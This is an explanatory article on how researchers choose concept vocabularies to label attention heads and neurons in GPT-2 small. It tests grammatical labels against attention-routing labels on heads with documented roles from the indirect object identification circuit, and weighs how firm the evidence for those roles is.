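# Choosing the concepts used to describe attention heads and neurons, and testing them on components already understood

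## Attention heads, neurons and the words used to describe them

Mechanistic interpretability examines the internal parts of a trained neural network to learn how it computes its answers. In much of the work on language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, researchers take one small part of the network, called a component, and describe in a few words what it does. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and now a standard test subject in the field, has 144 attention heads and tens of thousands of neurons, far too many to study one at a time. Researchers therefore automate the labelling, but they must first choose a concept vocabulary, the set of concepts the labels may use.

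Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. At each word, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11, counting both from zero) attends mostly to the word just before. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it with head 2.2 as a "previous token head", and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses it as its example because it shows the pattern more strongly.

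An idealised head of this kind can be described by position in a single entry, which is that it attends one token back. Describing it by the parts of speech it attends to produces a list of weak associations, most of them facts about English word order. In "The old dog slept by the door", the head attends from "old" to a determiner, from "dog" to an adjective, from "slept" to a noun and from "by" to a verb. Over a long text, each word receives all the attention from the word after it, whatever its part of speech, so "noun" and "verb" predict almost nothing about where the attention goes. Some correlations appear if the researcher also records which word the head attends from. For example, it often attends from nouns to determiners and adjectives, because these often come just before nouns in English.

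A grammatical label can also seem to fit a head that only attends to the previous token. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a language model from Google, and found four that put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average. They also measured how often the fixed rule "pick the previous word" identifies grammatical relations correctly. The rule finds the word to which a preposition attaches 61.8% of the time, and the verb to which a particle belongs, such as "give" for the "up" in "give up", 91.4% of the time. BERT's best heads for those two relations scored 66.7% and 99.1%, so position alone accounts for nearly all of the apparent grammar in the case of prepositions. Someone who described heads only by grammatical relations could mistake a purely positional head for one that tracks verb particles.

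### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 and BERT are both transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each component reads from the stream and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between all the layers, since it does no processing itself. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

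Because components only ever add to the stream, the final scores are a sum with one direct contribution from each component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out. This is what makes it sensible to ask how a single head or neuron pushes a prediction. (A component also has indirect effects, through later components that read what it added.)

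An attention head has two halves. The QK circuit determines where the head looks. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position where the head is working and $x_j$ the stream at a position it may read from, the attention weight between them is, up to a constant scaling factor,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is a learned matrix that scores every pair of positions. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so each position has one unit of attention to divide among the tokens before it and itself. The OV circuit determines what the head writes, given those weights:

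$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $W_O W_V$ is a second learned matrix, which transforms the vector at each source position. The head adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at position $i$.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. In their thought experiment, they run an attention-only model once and record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. The QK circuits play no part in the second run, and the prediction scores become a linear function of the tokens. Elhage and colleagues also explain how a QK matrix can pick out "one token back". The model adds a vector for each position to the token's own vector. If those position vectors follow sine waves, a shift by one position is a rotation, which the matrix can contain.

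Between the attention layers sit MLP layers, which usually have about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A neuron works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. It compares the stream with its input weights, passes the result through a non-linear function $g$ to get its activation, and adds its output vector in proportion:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\mathrm{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g\left(w^{\mathrm{in}}_u \cdot x\right)$$

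Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a kind of memory lookup, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights hold what the model adds when the pattern occurs.

Individual neurons are hard to describe because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines a feature as a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that reconstructs the model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Each unit provides one direction in activation space, which is treated as a learned feature.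 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads are polysemantic too, so a single label for a whole head may be too coarse whatever vocabulary is used.

### Descriptions as concepts with strengths

A description of a component, in the sense that matters for automatic labelling, is a set of concepts with a measured strength for each. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the form. For component $k$ and a list of concepts $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the description is the set of pairs $(c_j, s_{kj})$, ranked by the size of $s_{kj}$, and the component's main label is the concept at the top:

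$$c_k^* = \arg\max_j |s_{kj}|$$

The strength can be a correlation or a share of attention. For the concept "previous token", Chouman and colleagues use the fraction of a head's attention that falls one position back, so an ideal previous-token head scores 1.

A closed vocabulary is a list of concepts that researchers fix in advance, such as 40 facial attributes for a network that generates faces or ten object classes for a network that sorts small photographs. With an open vocabulary, a second language model reads texts that strongly activated the component and writes a label in its own words. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey this newer practice in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as example labels. They object to fixed lists because a model may have learned something nobody thought to include.

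Free text also has drawbacks. Feldhus and Kopf report that the labels are often too broad and change with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them. A fixed list lets one measure every component on the same scales and so rank all 144 heads by how strongly they attend one token back. With free text, someone first has to decide whether "preceding word" and "local context" are the same label.

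An open vocabulary is also limited, because the labelling model can only describe the evidence it receives. If that evidence is a set of highlighted words, its descriptions will tend to be about words. Given the targets of head 4.11 without the positions from which the head attended to them, the model would receive determiners, verbs and commas in no particular order, and might still produce a description. Sharkey and colleagues point out that looking for what the most activating examples have in common often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. They also cite a study of BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

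### Surface and function, input and output, position and content

People discussing the words used to describe attention heads and neurons tend to confuse three distinctions between concepts with one another, partly because the previous-token head falls clearly on one side of each.

Descriptions of attention heads and neurons can use surface features or functional concepts. A surface feature, such as part of speech, capitalisation or grammatical dependency, is visible in the text itself. A functional concept describes what a component does in the model's computation, such as "copies a name to the end of the sentence". "Previous token" is a functional concept because it describes the relation between the position where the head works and the position it reads from. It is not a property of a single token, since every token except the last is the previous token of another.

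Another distinction is whether a head selects a token for its position or its content. A functional concept can involve both. For example, induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They use content to match the earlier occurrence and position to select the token after it.

Grammar and position are also hard to separate when measuring attention. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) studies four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had labelled subject-verb heads. To get this label, a head must put its largest attention weight at verbs on the subject at least 10% more often than predicted by a positional baseline, which is the word immediately before the verb. Without this baseline, a previous-token head could be mistaken for a subject-verb head when the subject comes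 right before its verb.

A description can be based on evidence about a component's input or its output. Sharkey and colleagues write that it can give the cause of the component's activation or what happens afterward, and preferably both. An input-based description of a neuron covers the texts that activate it, and an output-based one covers the predictions that change when it is active. "Input" does not mean the same thing as "surface", and an output-based description can be purely grammatical, as with a neuron that raises the scores of plural nouns.

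### A head has two results

For attention heads, the word "output" is ambiguous. It could mean the attention weights $A_{ij}$ that a head computes, or the vector $h_i$ that it then adds to the residual stream. Chouman and colleagues advise drawing the vocabulary from the outputs that a type of component produces, and for heads they take this to mean where the attention goes. All four concepts they settled on for GPT-2 small measure shares of attention, and none measures $h_i$. So although their advice refers to outputs, for heads it amounts to describing the QK side.

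The difference matters in practice because a large weight can have a small effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) expresses a head's result as a sum of transformed input vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so the length of the vector matters as much as the weight. Suppose a head gives token $a$ a weight of 0.8 and token $b$ a weight of 0.2, and the transformed vectors have lengths 1 and 10. The contributions then have sizes 0.8 and 2, so $b$ contributes two and a half times as much as $a$ with a quarter of the attention. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) summarises the earlier finding that frequent tokens often receive high weights but have small vectors.

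In an extreme case, Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates one text from the next. They calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, slightly changing the attention weights on that marker would change BERT's loss very little. They suggest that a head attends to the marker when its usual function does not apply. A label based on weights alone would correctly describe many heads as attending most to the separator, but would reveal almost nothing about what those heads contribute. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) found that some heads tracked single dependency types better than simple baselines did, but they also warned that attention weights may not reveal much of what such models have learned about syntax.

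Two heads can share a routing label but differ in what their output vectors do in later layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) traces which heads in GPT-2 read what other heads write. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 are both previous-token heads, but only 4.11 is the top-ranked writer into the part of each of the five induction heads that determines which tokens can attract attention. The label "attends one token back" is correct for both heads but doesn't distinguish them, and a list of parts of speech would not show the connection to the induction heads at all.

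### Why the vocabulary comes before the measurement

A labelling run over a closed list can only return concepts on that list. If "previous token" is missing, more text or better statistics won't produce it. The main label is the concept with the largest value, so the procedure always returns one, even if no concept on the list fits. Given only grammatical concepts, it will label head 4.11 with whichever part of speech correlates best, and in a table of results that label looks like any other. The choice of concepts can therefore decide a study's outcome. In GPT-2 small, Chouman and colleagues recovered 3 of 16 heads with documented roles using grammatical labels and 13 using labels for where a head directs its attention.

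Requiring a minimum strength helps, because the procedure can then return no label when every association is weak. But the strengths alone do not show whether the head does nothing definite, does several unrelated things, or does one thing that the list has no word for.

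## Attention heads with documented roles, and how firm the evidence is

To test a concept vocabulary, researchers need components whose roles they already know. Most reference sets take the bulk of their attention heads from a study of one small task in one model, GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes a text that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes.

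GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences. This measure is lenient because it compares only the two names, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

### One sentence through the circuit

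A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this using a circuit, a subset of components that together produce a behaviour.

The model first has to detect that "John" has occurred before. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Head 0.10 does the same less sharply. The model also detects the repeat by a longer route. The previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend from "went" to the first "John" and copy information about it to "went". The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 then attend from the second "John" to "went", because "went" now contains the information that "John" came before it. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 do the same more weakly.

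The remaining heads work at the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next one. The S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (the S stands for "subject") put about half of their attention on the second "John". They read the information that earlier heads stored there, and their output shifts the attention of the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, away from John. The name movers attend to names and copy them to the output. As a result of the shift, they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average.

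Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the names' scores. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) generally take over the copying only if the experimenter removes the main name movers.

### The measurements behind the roles

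Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which measures how much one head affects the output through one later part of the model. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and stored the activations from both. Then they reran the original with every other head frozen at its original output and the head being tested set to its output from the copy, and recorded the changed input to the later part. In a final run, they inserted only that input and measured the change in the logit difference. The logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", and it averages 3.56 in the intact model.

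When the later component is the final residual stream, this procedure identifies the name movers, because patching any of them sharply reduces the logit difference. It also identifies the two negative heads, which increase the difference when patched. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by patching into the name movers' queries, the vectors $W_Q x_i$ that a head uses to search earlier positions. Patching all four S-inhibition heads at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

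Path patching shows that a head affects a later component, but not what it contributes, so each class of head also needed its own test. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score. They passed the residual stream at a name through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, then checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This was true for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative heads, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

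The most informative test concerns the S-inhibition heads. Their message could contain the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (wherever the first "John" stood). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. If the source sentence has different names in the same places, the logit difference falls from 3.55 to 2.45, and the model still prefers "Mary". If it has the same names but with the first two swapped ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"), the difference falls to −0.99 and the model prefers "John". Over all six combinations a simple sum fits well:

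$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the place information is original and −1 if it is inverted. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted one. The heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence, and the name itself matters less.

Wang and colleagues also tested the early heads outside the task. They fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, so that grammar and meaning could play no part, and measured how much each head attended to the position expected from its role.

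| Role | Heads | Main evidence in the name sentences | Result on repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Path patching into the induction heads' keys | The two highest previous-token scores of all heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 (0.10 weaker) | Path patching into S-inhibition heads | 0.1 and 3.0 are in the top three; 0.10 fails the test |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9 weaker) | Path patching into S-inhibition heads | 5.5 and 6.9 are in the top five for attention and the top 20 for raising the correct next token |
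| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Path patching into the name movers' queries; swapped signals | No role-specific test |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Path patching to the output; copy score | Most movers, backups included, write towards the correct next token |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Path patching to the output; negative copy score | Both lower the correct next token |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Path patching after removal of the name movers | As for name movers |

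(A key, $W_K x_j$, is the vector that a query is compared with, so patching keys changes which tokens can attract attention.)

Reference sets also include three roles that Wang and colleagues did not define. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that already appears in the text when earlier layers predict it again. The standard example is head 10.7, a negative name mover that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*, so this role is a more general account of a negative name mover. Successor heads write the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday". Capital heads write the capital city of a country they attend to. The natural way to measure both is to use a variant of the copy score, passing "Monday" or "France" through the OV circuit and checking whether "Tuesday" or "Paris" comes out near the top. This test shows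 what a head would write if it attended to the word, but not how often it attends to it.

### Weak spots in the answer key

The published circuit passes some demanding tests. When Wang and colleagues kept only its heads and replaced every other head's output with an average, the model retained 87% of the logit difference. The average is taken over sentences with the same template but unrelated names, so it keeps the grammar and removes information about which name occurred where.

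If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, as Wang and colleagues propose, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

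The results on backup name movers are another reason to use the key carefully. Removing all three name movers at once lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups compensate. The eight backups also differ in what they do. Four behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and writes mostly in favour of the wrong name, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight somewhat arbitrarily, taking heads outside the other classes with an effect above 2%. A vocabulary that gives 11.2 and 10.10 different labels may therefore describe them better than the key, which gives them the same one, yet a recovery test would count one of the two labels as an error.

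The list as a whole may also have gaps. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a complete circuit $C$ should behave like the full model $M$ even after both lose the same heads $K$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should stay small for every choice of $K$. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mix heads from several classes, so they give little hint of what is missing. The study also says little about MLP layers, although removing all of them after the first turns the logit difference negative.

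Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by copying the token they attend to. In this task that token is "went", which would not be useful to copy, and the heads instead supply information about the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads do this, and they list several checks on the induction and duplicate-token heads that they skipped for lack of time. So "induction" correctly describes where 5.5 and 6.9 attend and what they do on random tokens, but it does not fully describe their role in the task for which they were included in the key.

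The documented roles are also very public. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 outlines the circuit but credits it to Anthropic, although the team worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. The answer also gives 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads, whereas Wang and colleagues validated 5.5 and 6.9. A labelling system built on such a model could therefore label a documented head from memory and repeat mistakes like these.

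### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Researchers usually assign a role after some combination of removing the component, reading information from it and putting its activation back. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass these tests also pass a harder one. He distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
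- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's own activation in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the original one.

Cross-prompt transfer is the strongest of these because it tests whether the information attributed to the head works in a new context. If a head carries the instruction "add", moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

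Quirke tested three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on five families of short problems: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. He set each head's output to zero and looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one family much more than on the others. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family (counting the control as a family), a set of five heads was cleanly selective. Classifiers trained on the outputs of the selected sets identified the problem family with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93.

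The clearest case is clock arithmetic in Qwen. Removing the five selected heads lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family is 0.486. The leading head is the first head in the first layer. Restoring its activation at the prompt positions repairs 0.82 of the damage, compared with only 0.06 at the answer positions. On this evidence, a researcher might well call it the head that reads which time operation the prompt specifies.

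Quirke then patched the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. As a control, he patched in an activation from another subtraction prompt, and it rose by 1.338. A source prompt that never asked for addition worked slightly better, so the head cannot be delivering "add". Without this control, the first result could easily have been published as evidence of transfer. Implausible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, so the patch apparently moved something general about the source prompt.

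The other cases also fail, mostly because the activations have almost no effect in a new prompt. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads whose activations repair the damage at prompt positions, and none transfers cleanly. One Mistral head for dates repairs 1.02 of the damage, but its activation shifts the source answer by only 0.001 in a new prompt. One Llama head for comparisons repairs 0.95 but then moves the answer in the wrong direction, by −0.21.

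Selectivity can also mislead. Head 23.12 in Qwen dominates the arithmetic set, which would have made "arithmetic head" the obvious label after the first screen, but it matters almost only at the answer positions, where it appears to support the correct answer. In a larger set of prompts, removing the top five arithmetic heads spoiled 9.2% of exact arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% in a control family, mostly clock problems.

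Quirke acknowledges that he ran the full transfer test, with all its controls, in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and that many of the older results are point estimates without confidence intervals. A negative result also means little unless the method can detect a positive one, so he borrowed a method from earlier research on "function vectors". He computed a direction for a task from Qwen's activations on worked examples and injected it into prompts that left the task open. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, a case closer to what the transfer test requires of a head. A second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. An injected direction overrode the prompt's instruction 94% of the time, against 33% for the best random direction, but the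 model formed a state strong enough to test in only one of three training runs.

The failed transfers show that the first three kinds of evidence can all be present without the fourth. These models could still have a portable "add" state, in MLP layers or spread over many heads. Quirke did not run the transfer test on the GPT-2 heads that serve as answer keys.

### Roles taken from psychology and logic

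Wang and colleagues traced what each head contributed to an output, then named their classes. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead fixed eight labels in advance, drawn from cognitive science: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference, and decision-making. GPT-4o broke reasoning questions into steps and gave each step one of these labels. Human annotators checked the results, which left 3,402 steps from 570 questions. Ma and colleagues recorded the output of every head while a model answered each step, trained a classifier to predict the label from these outputs, and ranked the heads by their contribution to its predictions.

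This is evidence of decodability, and almost silencing the top-ranked heads adds evidence of necessity. In Llama-3.1-8B, 84.7% of retrieval answers stayed close to the original after random heads were silenced, but only 8.2% did after the same number of retrieval heads were silenced. These heads clearly matter, but it is less clear that "retrieval" is the right word for them, because silencing a group of heads does not always do the most damage to the task the group is named for. Silencing the retrieval heads left 33.3% of knowledge-recall answers intact, fewer than the 38.4% left by silencing the recall heads, although a second metric, based on text similarity, does show more damage from silencing the recall heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing the mathematics heads left more mathematics answers intact than silencing random heads did.

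The groups are also large. The "inference" label covers 139 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and silencing them all together cannot show that the label fits each one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that assigning one function to each head is a simplification. They also shifted the retrieval heads' activations in the direction associated with correct answers. This raised the same model's accuracy on 49 retrieval questions from 57.1% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions.

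Because the list of eight functions is fixed in advance, the classifier has to describe every head in terms of those functions, and none of them is "attends to the previous token" or "copies a name". Testing the classifier on heads with documented roles would show how it describes those heads. The main experiments don't include this test, although the paper cites earlier work on induction heads and on heads for information retrieval.

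*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and Pan, 2026) proposes roles for attention heads in logic problems such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". Unlike the cognitive functions, these roles came out of the analysis. Chen and colleagues first used ablation and patching to find which parts of the prompt matter at which depth in Qwen3-8B. The stated facts matter most in early layers and the logical expression in middle layers, and information collects at the last token of each segment. They then looked for attention patterns that fit these results. Splitting heads attend to the commas between segments, transmission heads move information towards the end of a segment, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False".

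The causal evidence here concerns layers and token positions. For the heads, Chen and colleagues rely on rules about attention patterns, and they do not remove a class of heads to test whether the model loses the matching step. A splitting head that attends to commas might have little effect, like the BERT heads that attend to the separator marker, so "splits the problem into parts" is a hypothesis about what the observed attention achieves. All three types of head keep their usual patterns in problems that the model gets wrong, so the patterns alone do not account for success.

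Chen and colleagues call their categories "idealized abstractions" because many heads fit more than one. They did not test the categories on heads with documented roles, though there were candidates in the same domain. Hong and colleagues (2025) had described locating, mover, processing and decision heads for simple implication problems in Mistral and Gemma models. Chen and colleagues discuss that work but study different models.

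### What a documented role usually means

The GPT-2 heads are still usable as known cases for testing concepts. Some do better on Quirke's four kinds of evidence than the heads he tested himself. In the S-inhibition experiment, a form of cross-prompt transfer, activations from a sentence with the names swapped reversed the model's choice, while activations from a sentence with different names in the same positions left "Mary" ahead. The duplicate-token and induction heads pass a similar test. Patching in outputs with altered position information produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, and changing only the names produced less than 8%. These transfers show much more than that a head matters, though they move a pointer between sentences built from the same templates, which is easier than moving an operation such as addition.

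The name movers have a large direct effect on the output and high copy scores, but as a group they fail a strict test of necessity, because the model performs almost as well without them. There is much less evidence for the role of the backup heads. Researchers only measured their effect after an ablation and looked at their attention. When researchers identify a head only by reading its OV matrix, as they might a successor or capital head, they have not yet shown that the model depends on it in any particular text.

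An entry in a reference set therefore usually records a role in one task, backed by some, but seldom all, of these kinds of evidence. "Head 9.9 is a name mover" means that in short sentences with two names, the head attends to one of them and raises that name's score, and that its OV circuit would copy almost any other name. The head may have other roles in ordinary text, and a labelling method that finds one of those would still be marked wrong when scored against the reference set.

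## Grammatical labels against attention-routing labels in GPT-2 small

Chouman and colleagues at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology set out to build a searchable catalogue of neural network components, not to compare vocabularies. People could question the catalogue in plain English, with queries such as "which heads copy earlier tokens?". For each component, it holds an identifier, a ranked list of concepts, the other components that tend to be active at the same time, statistics, and advice on how to intervene. Attention heads also have a field for attention measurements.

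The paper's first list of concepts worked badly on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and was replaced while the pilot version was still being built. An appendix calls the change a methodological lesson rather than a finding, but the main text uses the same numbers to validate a procedure for choosing concepts.

### The first list: 48 surface concepts

The first vocabulary contained parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective), dependency labels (subject, object, modifier), properties of single tokens (punctuation, capitals, digits, rarity) and bands of word frequency. Chouman and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 3,000 samples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each head and concept, they computed a Pearson correlation between attention and the presence of the concept. If $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $b_j$ is 1 when the token has the property and 0 otherwise, the correlation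 is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(b_j - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (b_j - \bar b)^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. A value of 1 means that attention rises and falls exactly with the property, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

This statistic penalises heads that pick out a single token. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 20 of them nouns, and a head at the end of the text puts all its attention on one noun. Its attention never goes to anything but a noun, yet the correlation with "noun" is only 0.20. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 20 nouns scores 1. To get above 0.30, a head would have to spread its attention evenly over at least three of them. Many of the documented heads are selective in just this way, since a name mover is useful because it picks one name and ignores the other. (Pooling the weights from many attending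 positions before computing the correlation would change these figures, and Chouman and colleagues do not say whether they did so.)

### The sixteen reference heads

The answer key consisted of 16 heads with documented roles. Chouman and colleagues took them from two sources: the name-sentence circuit of Wang and colleagues, and a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues that set out how to identify induction heads. They give numbers for only 13 of the 16:

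- **Name movers:** 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.
- **Backup name movers:** 10.10 and 11.2.
- **S-inhibition heads:** 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.
- **Induction heads:** 5.5, 5.8, 6.9 and 7.2.

Two of the induction head entries are doubtful. Head 7.2 is not one of the 26 heads in the name-sentence circuit. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which labels GPT-2's heads from learned features, lists it as "non-standard induction". Wang and colleagues call head 5.8 a "fuzzy" induction head. In their sentences, it puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the token after the first "John", although only the first token of the text receives more.

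A head counted as recovered if its strongest concept exceeded $r = 0.30$ "on the corresponding functional axis", so the concept also had to fit the head's documented role. None of the 48 grammatical concepts names a role, so deciding whether one fits requires judgement, and Chouman and colleagues do not publish a rule for matching concepts to roles. Their example of a success is a name mover whose attention correlated with proper nouns. Three of the 16 heads passed, which they attribute to surface correlations that happened to line up with the heads' functions.

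### Four routing concepts

The replacement vocabulary had four routing primitives, each measured as a share of a head's attention:

- **Induction target:** the share on the token that would continue a repeated pattern. In a sequence A B … A, this is the attention from the second A to B.
- **Indirect-object position:** the share on the name that correctly completes a name sentence, such as "Mary" in the sentence about the drink.
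- **Previous token:** the share on the token one position back.
- **Self:** the share on the position where the head is working.

Chouman and colleagues measured these on 30 sequences of repeated tokens, 30 name sentences built from templates, and 30 WikiText samples. They report that 13 of the 16 heads now passed the same threshold, $r > 0.30$.

The three misses were one backup name mover and two S-inhibition heads. Chouman and colleagues do not give the heads' numbers. They attribute the misses to a need for "richer relational primitives" than the four concepts supply. If the missed backup is one of the two they list, it is probably 11.2, which attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary". The other, 10.10, behaves much like an ordinary name mover.

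The explanation makes sense for the S-inhibition heads, but it leaves unclear why some of them passed. Wang and colleagues' circuit has only four S-inhibition heads, and all four are on the list, so two of them must have counted as recovered. Yet none of the four concepts describes what these heads are documented to do in the name sentences, which is to attend from the final "to" to the second "John". The second "John" is not the indirect object, the previous token or the final token itself, and it is not the induction target because the token after the earlier "to" is "the".

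Two S-inhibition heads may still have scored above 0.30 on one of the four, for instance by acting like induction heads on the repeated sequences, but that isn't their documented role. If a recovery requires the label to match the documented role, the count can't be higher than 11 of 16. Chouman and colleagues publish no scores for individual heads, so readers can't check which concept each of the 13 passed on.

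The "self" concept has a similar problem. Chouman and colleagues say it separates out copy-suppression heads, among others. But head 10.7, the standard example of a copy-suppression head, attends to earlier names in the name sentences, so a large share of attention on its own position doesn't distinguish it there.

### What else changed between the two runs

Grammatical concepts recovered 3 heads and routing concepts recovered 13, but the vocabulary was not the only difference between the runs.

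| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 48 surface concepts | 4 routing primitives |
| Text | 3,000 WikiText samples | 30 repeated-token sequences, 30 name sentences, 30 WikiText samples |
| Strength | Correlation between attention and a token property | Share of attention on a kind of position |
| Cut-off | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Heads recovered | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The same cut-off can be much stricter for one measure than for the other. In the 100-token example, the head that always attends to a noun has a correlation of 0.20 with "noun", but the share of its attention on nouns is 1. Chouman and colleagues still write "$r > 0.30$" for the second run and do not explain whether they converted the shares into correlations. If they compared the shares directly with 0.30, the second test was much easier for a selective head to pass.

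The change of text probably matters too. Name movers and S-inhibition heads have documented roles only in sentences with two names, one of them repeated. Such sentences are presumably rare in the encyclopedia articles used in the first run, while the second run used the kind of sentence in which Wang and colleagues had found those roles. The choice of text can matter even for a single concept. Head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the induction target in name sentences, so it would fail a cut-off of 0.30 there. But no induction head is among the three misses, so head 5.8 must have passed on other text, presumably the repeated tokens.

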